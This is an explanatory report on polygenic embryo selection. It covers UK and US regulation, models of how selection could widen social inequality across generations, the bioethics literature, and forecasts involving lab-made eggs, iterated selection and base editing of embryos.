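The clinic's founder, the embryologist Cristina Hickman, alerted the regulator and the press to the problem. She doubts that a clinic could lawfully overrule a patient's choice between two healthy embryos. In Progress Educational Trust's *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P*, she argues that if a patient asked for embryo one and the clinic insisted on embryo three, a judge would not side with the clinic.

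Thompson rejects both parts of the couples' approach. He says patients have no automatic right to the full file, because data about an embryo is not the patient's personal data if nobody can lawfully use it to make treatment decisions in Britain. He adds that a British clinician who acts on a preference based on polygenic scores would be acting unlawfully and would face regulatory action, wherever the scoring took place.

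The first point is open to dispute. Progress Educational Trust's *PGT-P in the UK*, a reply to Thompson, says that British data protection law treats genetic data linked to an identifiable patient as personal data, and that patients generally have a right to see it. The biology partly supports this, because almost every variant in an embryo comes from one of the parents, so the file reveals something about them. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

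For the second point, Thompson relies on a condition in every clinic's licence that forbids transferring an embryo if it, or material taken from it, has undergone an unauthorised test that supplies genetic information. The wording leaves it unclear whether a new analysis of old data counts as a test. If it does, the condition could prevent a couple from using any of their scored embryos, whatever their results. Thompson describes a narrower rule that depends on why the patient prefers an embryo.

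A rule about motives is hard to enforce. The Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, points out that patients may not tell the clinic why they prefer a particular embryo. Clinics generally don't object to a couple's choice if it poses no medical risk, according to the European Institute of Bioethics. The HFEA could more easily stop clinics from releasing the data, if its reading of data protection law is correct.

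This loophole is much smaller in France and Germany, where most couples have no genetic data on their embryos to send abroad. France does not allow routine chromosome testing of embryos, and in Germany an ethics commission must approve each case.

### Travelling for treatment

British, French and German rules bind clinics at home, so these couples could still travel to the United States, complete the whole treatment there and use any score an American clinic will accept. Bringing the embryos back may cause trouble. As worded, the British licence condition would also cover an embryo scored in California and then shipped to a clinic in London.

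IVF with embryo scores in the United States can cost more than $50,000 before flights and hotels. A British couple who have IVF at home and send only the embryo data to an American company avoid most of that cost. They pay the company's fee on top of an ordinary IVF bill. Data transfer could therefore bring embryo scores to couples who could not afford treatment abroad, though for now they would have to know that the option exists.

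Americans in states with stricter laboratory rules would not have to travel as far. For example, a New Yorker who saw one of Nucleus's subway advertisements in 2025 might only have had to visit a clinic in another state.

### Parental freedom and restriction

One argument for leaving the decision to parents is that a couple with several healthy embryos must transfer one of them first, and without scores they choose by appearance or at random. Even weak information might improve that choice, and it does not harm the embryos. One seller, Schleede, tells WYSU (2026) that risk-averse customers do not want to "simply roll the dice". The Progress Educational Trust's reply to Thompson recommends honest counselling instead of a blanket ban, as in other areas of fertility medicine where patients receive uncertain information.

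Supporters of restriction doubt that counselling can do this when companies profit from optimism. ASRM accepts that people should be free to decide about polygenic screening, but says autonomy alone does not justify offering an unproven test widely. The survey evidence gives these objections some support. Approval fell sharply when people read about possible concerns first, so what a company chooses to mention could greatly affect its sales.

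Thompson also argues for restriction because screening may reduce a couple's chance of having a baby at all. The HFEA's scientific advisers concluded in June 2024 that patients could reject embryos that would have become healthy children because of a small risk that might never materialise. This objection is strongest when couples discard embryos because of their scores, since they then have fewer chances of a pregnancy. Couples who only rank their embryos keep them all, though some may delay a pregnancy if they transfer an embryo with a better score but a poorer appearance. A regulator could address the harm by discouraging clinics from excluding embryos, while still allowing them to rank.

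Better scores would not remove objections based on disability. ASRM warns that including schizophrenia but not asthma in a test panel may suggest that some conditions are more worth avoiding than others, and may stigmatise people with those conditions. Defenders of choice can reply that existing tests for single-gene diseases, which most countries allow, do the same. Anyone who accepts those tests but rejects polygenic ones therefore needs another reason, such as that the evidence is weaker or the conditions are less serious.

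### Which rules would reduce inequality

Most of the rules and statements in this section were not written with inequality in mind. CLIA inspectors check laboratories, NAD checks advertisements, and the British test depends on how serious a disease is. Grebe and colleagues explicitly set social issues aside. ASRM does discuss access, noting that insurance doesn't cover the scores and that only people who can pay can get them. It recommends fair access to testing and counselling, and more diverse genetic data, but doesn't say who should pay for either.

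Each kind of rule would still affect stratification, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without restrictions, 10% of children in rich families and 2% of other children come from selected embryos, and that selection adds three IQ points on average. The gap between the two groups' average IQs then grows by 8% of three points, or 0.24 points. The other rows use different assumptions for different policies.

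| Policy | Rich families using scores | Other families using scores | Average gain | Added gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10% | 2% | 3 points | 0.24 |
| Ban, but some rich couples go abroad | 2% | 0% | 3 points | 0.06 |
| Only validated scores allowed | 10% | 2% | 4 points | 0.32 |
| Honest advertising puts off three in ten buyers | 7% | 1.4% | 3 points | 0.17 |
| Free scores for IVF patients | 10% | 4% | 3 points | 0.18 |
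| Free scores and free IVF for all | 10% | 8% | 3 points | 0.06 |

A ban that only the rich can evade makes access to the scores more exclusive. But it also shrinks the gap between the rich and everyone else, because far fewer rich couples go abroad than would have used a clinic at home. This effect weakens as more couples get around the ban, and it would be much smaller if all British patients could get scores by sending a file to America.

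Lists of permitted conditions in effect ban scores for intelligence and height. They also direct testing for the listed diseases towards the families with the greatest medical need. Public money can then help those families. In England, for example, the National Health Service pays for up to three cycles of single-gene testing for eligible couples. A country could in principle add polygenic scores to its list for couples with a high family risk, who would get the largest absolute reduction in risk.

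Validation standards protect buyers from worthless scores, but they could widen the gap between groups. If a regulator removed the weakest products, people who could afford the rest would gain more. A standard could also require companies to report accuracy separately for each ancestry group and to shrink their predictions to match. Couples of African ancestry would then know that they were getting less accurate scores for the same price, but their scores would not improve until researchers collected better data.

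Honest advertising would reduce inequality mainly by reducing demand. Martschenko and Trejo fear that even inaccurate scores could divide society if people come to see selected children as superior, and honest advertising could weaken that division too. British regulators have enforced advertising rules more actively than NAD enforces its own. In 2021 they sent every licensed fertility clinic a notice about misleading claims on success rates, prices and extra treatments. The advertising regulator, the ASA, later used AI to monitor clinics' online advertisements, collecting 9,340 between September 2024 and October 2025. The ASA's *UK fertility clinics achieve high compliance following enforcement* reports that 96.7% of the advertisements it assessed now follow the rules. Those rules cover fertility treatment in general, so the result doesn't show how well they would work against an American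 company selling intelligence scores.

Public funding is the only one of these policies that reduces the gap by giving poorer families more of the benefit, though free polygenic scores alone would reach only IVF patients. In October 2025 the Trump administration announced cheaper fertility drugs and guidance to help employers offer fertility benefits. Both could make IVF more affordable, but neither limits what parents may select for or pays for scores. If they mostly help people with good jobs, they could increase the number of children born from selected embryos without making access much more equal.

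## Population projections: could selection divide society?

How far embryo selection could change a society depends on how many couples use it and how much each child gains. Laws, prices and attitudes determine the number of couples, and models and sibling studies provide estimates of the gain. In the near future, the effect on a country's average is too small to measure, although the selected children could differ noticeably from everyone else.

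### Why a negligible average can hide a visible difference

Suppose that 2% of births follow IVF, that a tenth of those couples select for intelligence, and that each selected child gains 7 IQ points, about what Nucleus's stated accuracy would give with ten embryos. The average IQ of all children then rises by

0.02 × 0.10 × 7 = 0.014 points

Only one child in 500 comes from a selected embryo, so the calculation spreads that child's 7 points over 500 children.

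In a population with an average IQ of 100, about 2.3% of people score above 130. Among the selected children, whose average is 107, about 6.3% do. (Selection also narrows the spread of scores slightly, which lowers the figure to 5.7%.) The proportional increase is larger at higher scores because a normal distribution thins quickly at the ends. The share above 145 rises about fourfold, from 0.13% to 0.56%.

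In the United States, with 3.6 million births a year, these assumptions imply 7,200 selected children a year. About 450 of them would score above 130, compared with about 160 without selection. But roughly 82,000 children born each year would score that high without selection, so selected children would make up about 0.5% of that group. A private school full of selected children would have nearly three times the usual share of very high scorers, but the effect at a university that recruits nationally would be barely noticeable.

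An observer at that school could easily overestimate the effect of selection, because the children of couples who pay for embryo scores would probably do well on tests anyway. If the children would have averaged 110 without selection, 9% of them would have scored above 130. A more realistic gain of 3 points would raise that to about 13%. The share in the general population is 2.3%, so selection accounts for only about a third of the difference between these children and the general population.

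### Changing the uptake, the gain and the income of the parents

The rows of the table use different assumptions. The third row shows the result if IVF accounts for the same share of births as in the United States and polygenic scores become as common as older embryo tests were in 2020. The last two rows show the results if IVF were used much more widely. The final column shows how large an advantage the richest tenth of families would gain over everyone else if they had all the selected children.

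| Births from IVF | Share of those selected | Gain | Rise in population average | Selected children among all those above 130 | Added gap, richest tenth and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 7 points | 0.014 | 0.5% | 0.14 |
| 2% | 10% | 3 points | 0.006 | 0.3% | 0.06 |
| 2.8% | 40% | 3 points | 0.034 | 1.8% | 0.34 |
| 10% | 50% | 3 points | 0.15 | 7.7% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 50% | 7 points | 0.35 | 12.7% | 3.5 |

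Which families use selection matters as much as how many do. In the first row, if all the selected children belonged to the richest 1% of families, they would make up a fifth of that group's children and raise its average by 1.4 points. The national average would rise by only 0.014 points.

Today's conditions are closest to the second row, or below it. A gap of several points between large social groups would require both a big increase in IVF use and a strong skew towards the rich.

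### What happens to the advantage in later generations

In *Emerging embryo-selection technologies are currently 'little more than snake oil'*, an extract from their 2026 book, Martschenko and Trejo worry mainly that genetic gaps between classes or ancestry groups would pass to later generations and could accumulate. Times Higher Education's *College graduates more likely to use gene-editing technology* reports a similar warning from Meyer and colleagues.

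Whether gaps accumulate depends on partners and on repeated selection. If r is the fraction of a person's added score that the partner also has, then

child's added score = parent's added score × (1 + r) / 2 + any new gain from selection

The value of r is 0 if the partner is average and unselected, and 1 if the partner is equally advantaged. The table starts from a gain of 7 points. Its middle value of r, 0.34, is the genetic correlation for education that a Norwegian study found between partners.

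| | Selected child | Grandchild's generation | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select once, r = 0 | 7 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Select once, r = 0.34 | 7 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Select once, r = 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Select every time, r = 0 | 7 | 10.5 | 12.3 | 13.1 |
| Select every time, r = 0.34 | 7 | 11.7 | 14.8 | 16.9 |
| Select every time, r = 1 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |

If families select in every generation but marry outside the group, the advantage levels off at 2 × gain / (1 − r), which is 14 points for r = 0 and about 21 for r = 0.34. In this simple model, the advantage grows without limit only if selected families marry one another exclusively.

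The last row describes a genetic caste like those in films. To produce it, every family would have to go through IVF in four successive generations, over about a century, and each time obtain around ten embryos that could all become children. The calculation also assumes that the scores remain accurate throughout. With a gain of 3 points per generation, the fourth generation would be 12 points ahead instead of 28.

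### How alike partners are

The value of r comes from assortative mating. Sunde, Eilertsen and Torvik estimated it from 1.5 million Norwegians in 212,070 extended families in *Understanding indirect assortative mating and its intergenerational consequences for educational attainment* (2025). They compared the partners of twins and of ordinary siblings to separate matching on genetic influences from matching on family background. Partners were more alike genetically than their years of schooling alone would predict, so people must also be choosing each other for things associated with education. Family background was particularly important.

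This makes 0.34 an uncertain guide for selected children. Selection changes a child's genes but not the family's background, so the added points might do less to attract a matching partner than the average correlation suggests. But if selection were common among rich families and their children married one another for social reasons, many would marry selected partners without intending to.

The advantage would fade faster for other traits. *Modeling assortative mating and genetic similarities between partners, siblings, and in-laws*, a study of 26,681 Norwegian couples, estimates the genetic correlation between partners at 0.37 for education but only 0.13 for height and 0.08 for depression. A gain in height would therefore shrink by about 44% in each generation without further selection. The same study found that siblings' education-linked variants correlate at 0.68, above the 0.5 expected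 if people chose partners at random. This suggests that a couple's embryos differ less than the standard formula assumes, so the gain from selecting for education would be about a fifth smaller.

Money and genes can also become linked through marriage. *Trading social status for genetics in marriage markets* (Abdellaoui, Borcan and colleagues, 2023) tested this in Britain and Norway using birth order. Earlier-born siblings tend to reach a higher social status for non-genetic reasons, and their spouses had genetic scores that predicted more education. A rich family could therefore gain a genetic advantage through marriage, without selecting embryos.

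If embryo reports became part of courtship, r could rise. *Social Mobility with Unobserved Heritable Characteristics* (Bidner and Knowles, 2018) models single people who care about their descendants' income but cannot see anyone's genes, so they judge possible partners by education and family history. In the model, only this lack of information prevents people from sorting completely by genotype. Anything that makes genes easier to infer increases sorting and lowers social mobility, so a certificate of a partner's polygenic scores would do both. The result assumes that everyone wants the same thing in a partner, which is not true of real people, so the model indicates the direction of the effect better than its size.

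In Bidner and Knowles's model, sorting by partner choice widens the spread of the population without changing its average. Under standard genetic inheritance, their formula implies that a lasting correlation of 0.34 between partners makes genetic variance about 50% larger than it would be under random pairing. If one child in 500 gained 7 IQ points through embryo selection, the variance of IQ would rise by less than 0.05%. Ordinary partner choice is therefore a far stronger source of genetic inequality than embryo selection at today's scale, but it produces a wider continuum rather than two separate groups.

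### Published models cover only pieces of the problem

No published model appears to track embryo selection, partner choice and inequality together over several generations. The tables above are simple arithmetic, and each formal model leaves out something essential.

Theories of assortative mating usually leave out selection. *A high-dimensional perspective of assortative mating* (2026) assumes that nothing selects for or against any trait and that partner preferences stay the same across generations. Economic models have entered this field only recently, according to *Genetic Endowments, Income Dynamics, and Wealth Accumulation Over the Lifecycle*, which uses one to connect education-linked genes with income and savings. In *The DNA of Enterprise*, Yang, Guo and Zhang (2026) modelled overlapping generations with polygenic scores for education and risk tolerance, and attributed about 28%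 of intergenerational persistence to these genetic endowments. Their model concerns entrepreneurs and wealth, but a model of this kind could be extended to embryo selection.

The closest thing to a projection of a divided society is a model of cloning. In *Economic Aspects of Human Cloning and Reprogenetics*, Saint-Paul (2002) imagined couples who can either have a child sexually, whose ability is the average of theirs, or raise a clone of the abler partner. If sexual reproduction otherwise leaves the distribution of ability unchanged, even a little cloning keeps adding people at the top. Their descendants mix with everyone else's until everyone has the highest level of ability. But if abler people have fewer children, the model leads to a top caste and a bottom caste whose women bear the clones.

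Embryo selection is much weaker than cloning, and its effects would be less extreme. The model still shows that the same technology can lead to equality or to castes, depending on who has children and with whom. Birth rates currently work against the spread of genetic variants linked to education. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* reports that people whose genes predict less education and lower earnings have more children, though the pattern reverses among mothers who had their first child at 22 or later. If people born from selected embryos also had small families, their advantage would spread slowly to the rest of society.

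### Selection beside the advantages of a rich home

In *Sources of Inequality at Birth*, Biroli, Martin-Bassols and colleagues (2026) directly compared genes and family background, using 45 traits and three surveys of older adults, two American and one English. They estimated how each trait was associated with a person's polygenic score, with their parents' social status, and with the combination of the two. They measured parental status using both parents' education and the father's occupation.

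A polygenic score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.207 standard deviations more schooling, and parental status one standard deviation higher with 0.336 more. Choosing among five embryos raises a score by about 0.8 standard deviations, which would mean 0.17 standard deviations more schooling. Growing up in a family one standard deviation above average status rather than one below it was associated with 0.67 standard deviations more, four times as much. This comparison probably overstates the relative effect of selection, because the study did not compare siblings. Herasight's own sibling results imply a gain of about 0.12 standard deviations.

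Parents of high status also pass on genes that the scores miss, so the association with parental status is not purely an effect of the home either. From family data, Sunde and colleagues attribute about 38% of the resemblance between parents' and children's education to the environment.

Biroli and colleagues found practically no interaction for education (the estimate was −0.003). A higher score went with about the same amount of extra schooling in rich and poor families. If selected embryos behaved the same way, a wealthy home would neither increase nor reduce the genetic gain, and the child would have both advantages. They caution that their scores contain a lot of measurement error and that an interaction might appear only in extreme circumstances, such as an abusive home.

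Martschenko and Trejo fear that selection against learning disabilities would widen the gap in high school graduation. Working-class children in the United States are already nearly twice as likely as upper-class children not to graduate. Suppose 10% of working-class children and 5% of upper-class children don't graduate. If every upper-class family selected embryos and their children gained 0.12 standard deviations of education, the upper-class rate would fall to 3.9%, and the ratio would rise from 2 to about 2.6. If one upper-class family in ten selected, the ratio would rise to only 2.05. Martschenko and Trejo are right about the direction, but the effect would be small unless uptake were very high.

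Whether a higher score leads to higher income also depends on social institutions. *Effects of Genetic Propensity for Education on Labor Market and Health Trajectories* (2026) reports, for example, that university graduates with high polygenic scores for education did not start at better-paying employers but were more likely to move to them later, perhaps because employers gradually recognised their productivity. The pattern applied only to jobs that require a degree.

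Changes in pay can affect inequality much more than who marries whom does. According to *Assortative Marriage and Geographic Sorting* (2025), inequality in the United States in 2000 would have been 7.4% lower if people had married at random. In the same study's simulations, a higher wage premium for college graduates raised household inequality by 27.5% with realistic marriage patterns and by 27.2% with random ones. *Educational Assortative Mating and Household Income Inequality* (2025) notes that most research finds changes in educational matching over time have had little effect on household inequality. A society that wanted to limit the effect of genetic advantages could therefore do a lot through wages and taxes.

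Martschenko and Trejo write that today's racial and class disparities do not come from systematic DNA differences, but that selection could create such differences artificially. Within one ancestry group, however, some genetic differences between social classes may already exist. In their review *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* (2025), Abdellaoui, Martin and colleagues report that low polygenic scores for education cluster in Britain's poorer coal-mining areas, partly because people with higher scores moved away. But they attribute about half of such a score's predictive power to family resources and assortative mating, so the real genetic differences are smaller than they appear from the scores. These findings don't apply to differences between ancestry groups, whose average scores cannot be compared.

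### What the ethical literature rests on

Researchers have written far more about whether selection would be fair than about how large its effects would be. In a 2026 review of the academic literature up to September 2024, Cohn and colleagues classified 54 articles by type and by the concerns they raise. Thirty-seven were commentaries, reviews or other opinion pieces, eight reported interviews or other qualitative research, and nine were quantitative.

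| Theme | Articles out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Uncertain net benefit | 44 |
| Parents' reproductive autonomy | 31 |
| Unequal access | 29 |
| Eugenics | 24 |
| Stigma and discrimination | 22 |
| Duty to choose the child with the best life | 17 |
| Changes to the population | 10 |
| Disability | 9 |
| Feminist analysis | 1 |

More than half of the articles raise the issue of unequal access, but none of the nine quantitative ones appears to estimate how it would change the differences between social groups. These nine are mostly surveys, calculations of the benefit to a couple, and studies connected with companies. The prediction that humanity could split permanently into genetic "haves" and "have-nots" appears in the literature as a suggestion by some bioethicists. Cohn and colleagues call fears about a loss of human diversity theoretical and rather unrealistic, though Herasight staff co-wrote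 the paper they cite for this.

The counts measure how often a subject comes up, but they are little help in judging whether the arguments are sound. The search covered only English-language articles and ended before companies began openly selling intelligence scores.

### Unequal access and the race for position

*Enhancement and Equality* (Bognar, 2012) gives a historical precedent for the worry about access. Before the 18th century, European rulers lived no longer than their subjects. Then new treatments appeared that only the rich could afford, such as inoculation against smallpox and cinchona bark for malaria. By the early 1800s, members of the English royal family were living 12.5 years longer than the average person. The treatments took many decades to spread, and by then the rich were using better ones.

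Bognar argues that poorer families have to pay for one new technology after another, even if each becomes affordable before the next arrives. This is an answer to the claim that embryo scores will soon be cheap, but the argument is weaker for these scores because a free older one may be nearly as good as a new one. Couples would still have to pay for IVF, however.

A separate argument concerns goods whose value depends on having more of them than other people do. Bognar gives the example of height. Tall people do better in the job market, but if all parents chose taller children, nobody would gain an advantage and everyone would have paid for the selection. He describes a game in which a couple's outcome is worth 2 if only they enhance their child, 1 if neither couple does, 0 if both do, and −1 if only the other couple does. Each couple does better by enhancing, whatever the other chooses,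 so both enhance and get 0, although each would have got 1 if neither had.

In a second game, enhancement imposes a wider social harm, c, on couples when both use it. If c is greater than 1, a share of 1/c of the population enhances (half at c = 2, a quarter at c = 4) and the rest hold back to avoid the harm. Bognar expects those who enhance to be people who are already better off. The legal scholar Peter Huang has also modelled such competition, along with the possibility that parents copy one another's choices, and found that the games can have several outcomes.

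Nobody has measured the payoffs in these games. In Meyer and colleagues' survey, reading that most other parents used embryo screening raised people's interest only slightly, which is some evidence that the race would start slowly. The benefits of intelligence also depend only partly on rank, since a more able doctor helps patients whatever the ability of other doctors. Anomaly (2014) makes the general point in *Public goods and procreation* that some children create value for other people that nobody pays for. Health is even less competitive. Trejo, who lives with chronic pain, writes with Martschenko that one person hurting less does not make another hurt more, and that he would struggle to justify denying parents an accurate score for chronic pain.

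Some defenders of enhancement conclude that a ban would make the rich worse off without helping anyone. Bognar replies that better health also improves a person's chances of getting a good job, so people without access to enhancement do lose something. This reply is convincing when many competitors have the advantage, but when only one child in 500 has it, the average loss to everyone else is tiny.

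Defenders also point out that rich parents already buy advantages through private schools, tutoring and safe neighbourhoods. Bognar accepts that genetic and environmental means are not morally different in themselves, but thinks society may restrict either if it greatly increases inequality without enough benefit. By that test, private schooling and parental wealth are currently the larger problem. A genetic advantage is unusual because no government can tax or redistribute it, and because children inherit, on average, only half of it when the other parent is average.

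### Disability, stigma and the charge of eugenics

Objections based on stigma do not depend on how many people select embryos. The expressivist objection is that choosing against embryos with a certain condition sends the message that the lives of people who have it are worth less. Some critics add that selection treats one genetic trait as enough to decide whether a person should exist. The expressivist objection applies to both single-gene tests and polygenic scores, but the second criticism fits polygenic scores less well because they raise or lower an estimated risk and often combine many diseases. Supporters reply that wanting to prevent a disease implies no disrespect for people who have it. That may be true of the parents' intentions, but it does not settle how the practice affects others. Cohn and colleagues quote a finding that biological explanations of psychiatric conditions have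 not reduced the social exclusion of people who have them.

Critics mean different things by the charge of eugenics. Francis Galton started the eugenics movement in the 19th century to improve whole populations, and governments sterilised many thousands of people in its name. Abdellaoui and colleagues note that its effects are visible in Swedish population records, where people whom the state had classed as severely disabled often remained childless until 1976. Jacobin's *Silicon Valley's Latest Dubious Offering* (2026) contrasts this coercion with what one promoter calls "liberal eugenics", which is supposed only to help parents improve their own children's chances.

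Embryo selection today is mostly voluntary, so the objection that eugenics was coercive mostly doesn't apply to it, though social pressure or insurers' demands could change that. The objection that eugenics ranked some lives as worthier than others does apply to a report that ranks embryos by intelligence, however few people buy it. The projected rise of 0.014 points is too small to achieve the eugenicists' aim of changing the population.

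### The duty to choose the best child, and who would pay

The best-known argument for embryo selection is procreative beneficence, the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life.

The principle depends on how good the information is. *Polygenic risk score for embryo selection*, which Savulescu himself co-wrote with Alex Polyakov and David Amor in 2022, concluded that the scores were not ready for use and that their overall benefit was uncertain at best. It also argues that a fertile couple who use IVF only to get the scores might have a less healthy child because of the treatment's risks. Scores have improved since then, but those risks remain, and women bear nearly all of the physical burden of IVF.

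Procreative beneficence is also a principle for individual couples, and it doesn't account for what happens if everyone follows it. Following it when selecting for height leads to the race Bognar describes. Selecting against disease doesn't lead to such a race, and the main question there is who pays for it.

*Post genetic revolution dynamics* (2024) summarises the usual remedy of subsidising the technology so that the worst off also benefit. Bognar favours public provision too, but says that even universal use cannot by itself reduce inequality. An example using diabetes suggests that it could. Suppose that poor families have a 20% risk of diabetes and rich families 10%. If every family chose the lowest-risk embryo out of five using a score as accurate as Herasight's, the risks would fall to about 10.5% and 4.4%. The gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to about 6, although poor children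 would then be 2.4 times as likely as rich ones to develop diabetes, up from twice.

Cohn and colleagues report that public funding looks unlikely for now, because budgets are limited, the benefit is unproven and the scores work less well for people of many ancestries. Nearly every couple would also have to agree to IVF to reach the result in the example.

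## Forecasts: how AI could change the pace of human genetic selection

The projections so far assume today's technology: a handful of embryos per couple, one round of selection per human generation, and scores that explain about a fifth of the variation in IQ. AI could improve the scores, but the other two limits are biological, and removing them would change the results far more.

### Shulman and Bostrom's forecast of 2014

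The best-known forecast is *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who worked on it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They simulated ten million couples and always picked the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. According to Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, they assumed that common variants account for half of the variation in adult IQ and that the polygenic score captures all of that half. The standard deviation among one couple's embryos is then 15 × √(0.5/2), or 7.5 points. The simulation also did not account for embryos that fail to become children.

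The last column of the table rescales their results to the R² of 19% that Nucleus reports for its newest score.

| Selection | IQ gain, 2014 forecast | IQ gain at R² of 19% |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.0 |
| Best of 10, five generations running | under 65 | under 40 |
| Best of 10, ten generations running | under 130 | under 80 |

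The last two rows are upper limits, because each generation of selection uses up some of the variation that the next one needs.

Shulman and Bostrom took the figure of one half from a study of only 3,511 people. Gwern later pooled a dozen such estimates and got 33%, or 44% after correcting for unreliable tests. Nucleus's score has 38% of the accuracy (R²) that the 2014 paper assumed but gives 62% of the gain, because the gain is proportional to the square root of R².

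The social forecast in the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) has held up well. It said that embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years. If only people who already needed IVF used it, the effects were expected to be "socially negligible over one generation", and the controversy was expected to matter more than the children. Twelve years later there are at most a few hundred such children. There have also been a subway advertising campaign, a trade secrets lawsuit and a dispute over the law in Britain.

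### Eggs from blood and skin cells

A couple with five embryos gains 5.4 IQ points at Nucleus's accuracy. Raising R² to the 50% that Shulman and Bostrom assumed would increase the gain to 8.7 points. Keeping Nucleus's accuracy but raising the number of embryos to 100 would increase it to 11.6. In *What embryo selection can't do (yet)*, nayafia similarly argues that parents would need dozens or hundreds of embryos to choose among many traits. With 100 embryos, a couple could select equally on four unrelated traits, including IQ, and still gain 5.8 IQ points.

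Doctors cannot safely collect that many eggs. In vitro gametogenesis (IVG) would instead make eggs or sperm in the laboratory from ordinary cells. Scientists first turn a blood or skin cell into a stem cell, which can multiply almost without limit and become any type of cell. They then guide it through the stages of normal egg or sperm development.

In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi made eggs from mouse skin cells, and they produced healthy pups that later had pups of their own. The furthest reported step in humans comes from Conception, a company that works with Hayashi. Its June 2026 announcement, *The first early human eggs from stem cells*, describes turning blood cells into stem cells, then into miniature ovaries containing primary oocytes, an early stage of the egg. The company has not yet grown these oocytes to maturity, so they cannot be fertilised.

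Work on sperm is also at an early stage. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have turned stem cells made from skin or blood into early-stage human sperm cells, according to Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (2026). In *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*, Delange (2026) examines claims that scientists have made human sperm in the laboratory and finds that scientific and safety problems remain. Lab-made sperm would help infertile men but do little for selection within a couple, since most men already produce far more sperm than they need.

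Another method has produced human eggs that sperm can fertilise. *Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel* (Vazquez, 2026) describes this preliminary work, which uses the technique that cloned Dolly the sheep. Scientists replace the nucleus of a donor egg with one from a skin cell, then make the egg discard half its chromosomes. In experiments that a team in Oregon published in 2025, the chromosomes separated more or less at random, and none of the resulting embryos was normal. Even a perfected version would use up one donor egg for every egg it made, so it could give an infertile woman a genetically related child but would not give anyone 100 embryos.

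AI can help researchers interpret gene activity in growing cells and decide which culture conditions to try next. But the cells still need time to grow, and a lab-made egg could carry faults that appear only in the child or in the child's own children. Regulators would presumably want years of animal studies before allowing these eggs to be used, and computing cannot replace monitoring the first children born from them.

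If IVG did work, it could reduce or increase stratification. Many more couples might select embryos, because they would avoid the hormone injections and egg collection that now put fertile people off IVF. But each embryo would still need a biopsy and a test. This would cost $52,500 for 100 embryos at Extend Fertility's 2024 prices, and richer couples could afford larger batches. Their added advantage would be limited, because going from 100 embryos to 1,000 adds only 3.4 points for ten times the cost.

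Gwern expected hundreds of embryos per couple to yield gains of one to two standard deviations, enough for the children of current IVF users to dominate the next generation's elite positions. The formula gives a gain of about 14 IQ points for 500 embryos at Nucleus's accuracy, slightly less than one standard deviation. If the children of all American IVF patients gained this much, and IVF still accounted for 2.8% of births, they would make up about 29% of people with an IQ above 145. That is about ten times their share of births, but not enough to dominate.

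### Several generations in a laboratory dish

Shulman also described a more powerful use of lab-made eggs and sperm, called iterated embryo selection. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post, quotes its four steps from the 2014 paper:

1. Test a number of embryos and keep those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, within six months or less.
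3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes add up to a large total.

In one row of the earlier table of inherited advantages, families that used embryo selection married only one another and selected in every generation, gaining 28 points over four generations, or about a century. Iterated selection would fit those four generations into about two years, with no marriages and no births until the end.

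Nobody can yet do the second step, making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, in humans. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry from the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as the main obstacle. In about 2016, Gwern estimated that iterated embryo selection would take more than ten years to develop and cost between $1 million and $100 million to use. Nothing since then suggests that this was too pessimistic.

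Inbreeding is another problem, and better laboratory work would not solve it. If a couple used only their own embryos, the second round would cross brothers with sisters. On average, a quarter of each resulting embryo's genome would have two identical copies, which exposes harmful variants that usually do nothing because a healthy copy compensates. Using many donors avoids this but weakens the family relationship. After five rounds of crossing embryos from unrelated donors, each original donor would have contributed about 3% of the final embryo's DNA. Many parents would probably refuse a child who is barely related to them, whatever the predicted IQ. A parent could instead combine their own egg or sperm with one from the selected line, but the child would inherit only half of the accumulated gain.

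The scores might also become less accurate. Researchers have tested them on people within the normal range, and each round of crossing breaks up some of the correlations between the measured variants and the nearby variants that affect the trait. After ten rounds, an embryo with a predicted gain of 80 points would be so far outside the training data that the prediction would mean little. AI could help by identifying the causal variants, which would make the scores less dependent on those correlations.

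### The Columbia experiments on editing embryos

Selection can only choose among variants that the parents carry, whereas editing could add others. On 1 June 2026, Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University released a preprint describing experiments with base editing in human embryos. A base editor chemically changes one DNA letter. Older CRISPR methods cut both DNA strands, which can cause embryos to lose whole chromosomes. *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely* (Palmgren, 2026) reports that base editing avoided such large-scale damage in these experiments, but that some edits landed in the wrong place and some embryos were mosaic, meaning that only some of their cells carried the edit.

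The study appeared in *Nature* on 9 September. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) reports that the team edited single-cell embryos and followed them for six to seven days, until the stage at which a clinic could transfer them. The team targeted *PCSK9*, which affects cholesterol, and *HBG*, which affects a form of haemoglobin. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* explains that the team also obtained stem cells from the edited embryos, which gave them enough DNA for a detailed check. Nobody transferred an edited embryo to a womb. The Center for Genetics and Society notes that the preprint ended with a caveat about clinical use.

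Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times that Nucleus will support the next stage of the research, which includes editing embryos of about 100 cells. Nathan Treff of Nucleus, a co-author, hopes that couples could one day repair embryos they would otherwise discard. Repair would also give them more embryos to rank. With it, the San Francisco couple who had six viable embryos, only two of them free of a variant for hearing loss, could have chosen among all six. At Nucleus's accuracy, choosing among six embryos instead of two would raise the expected IQ gain from 2.6 points to 5.9.

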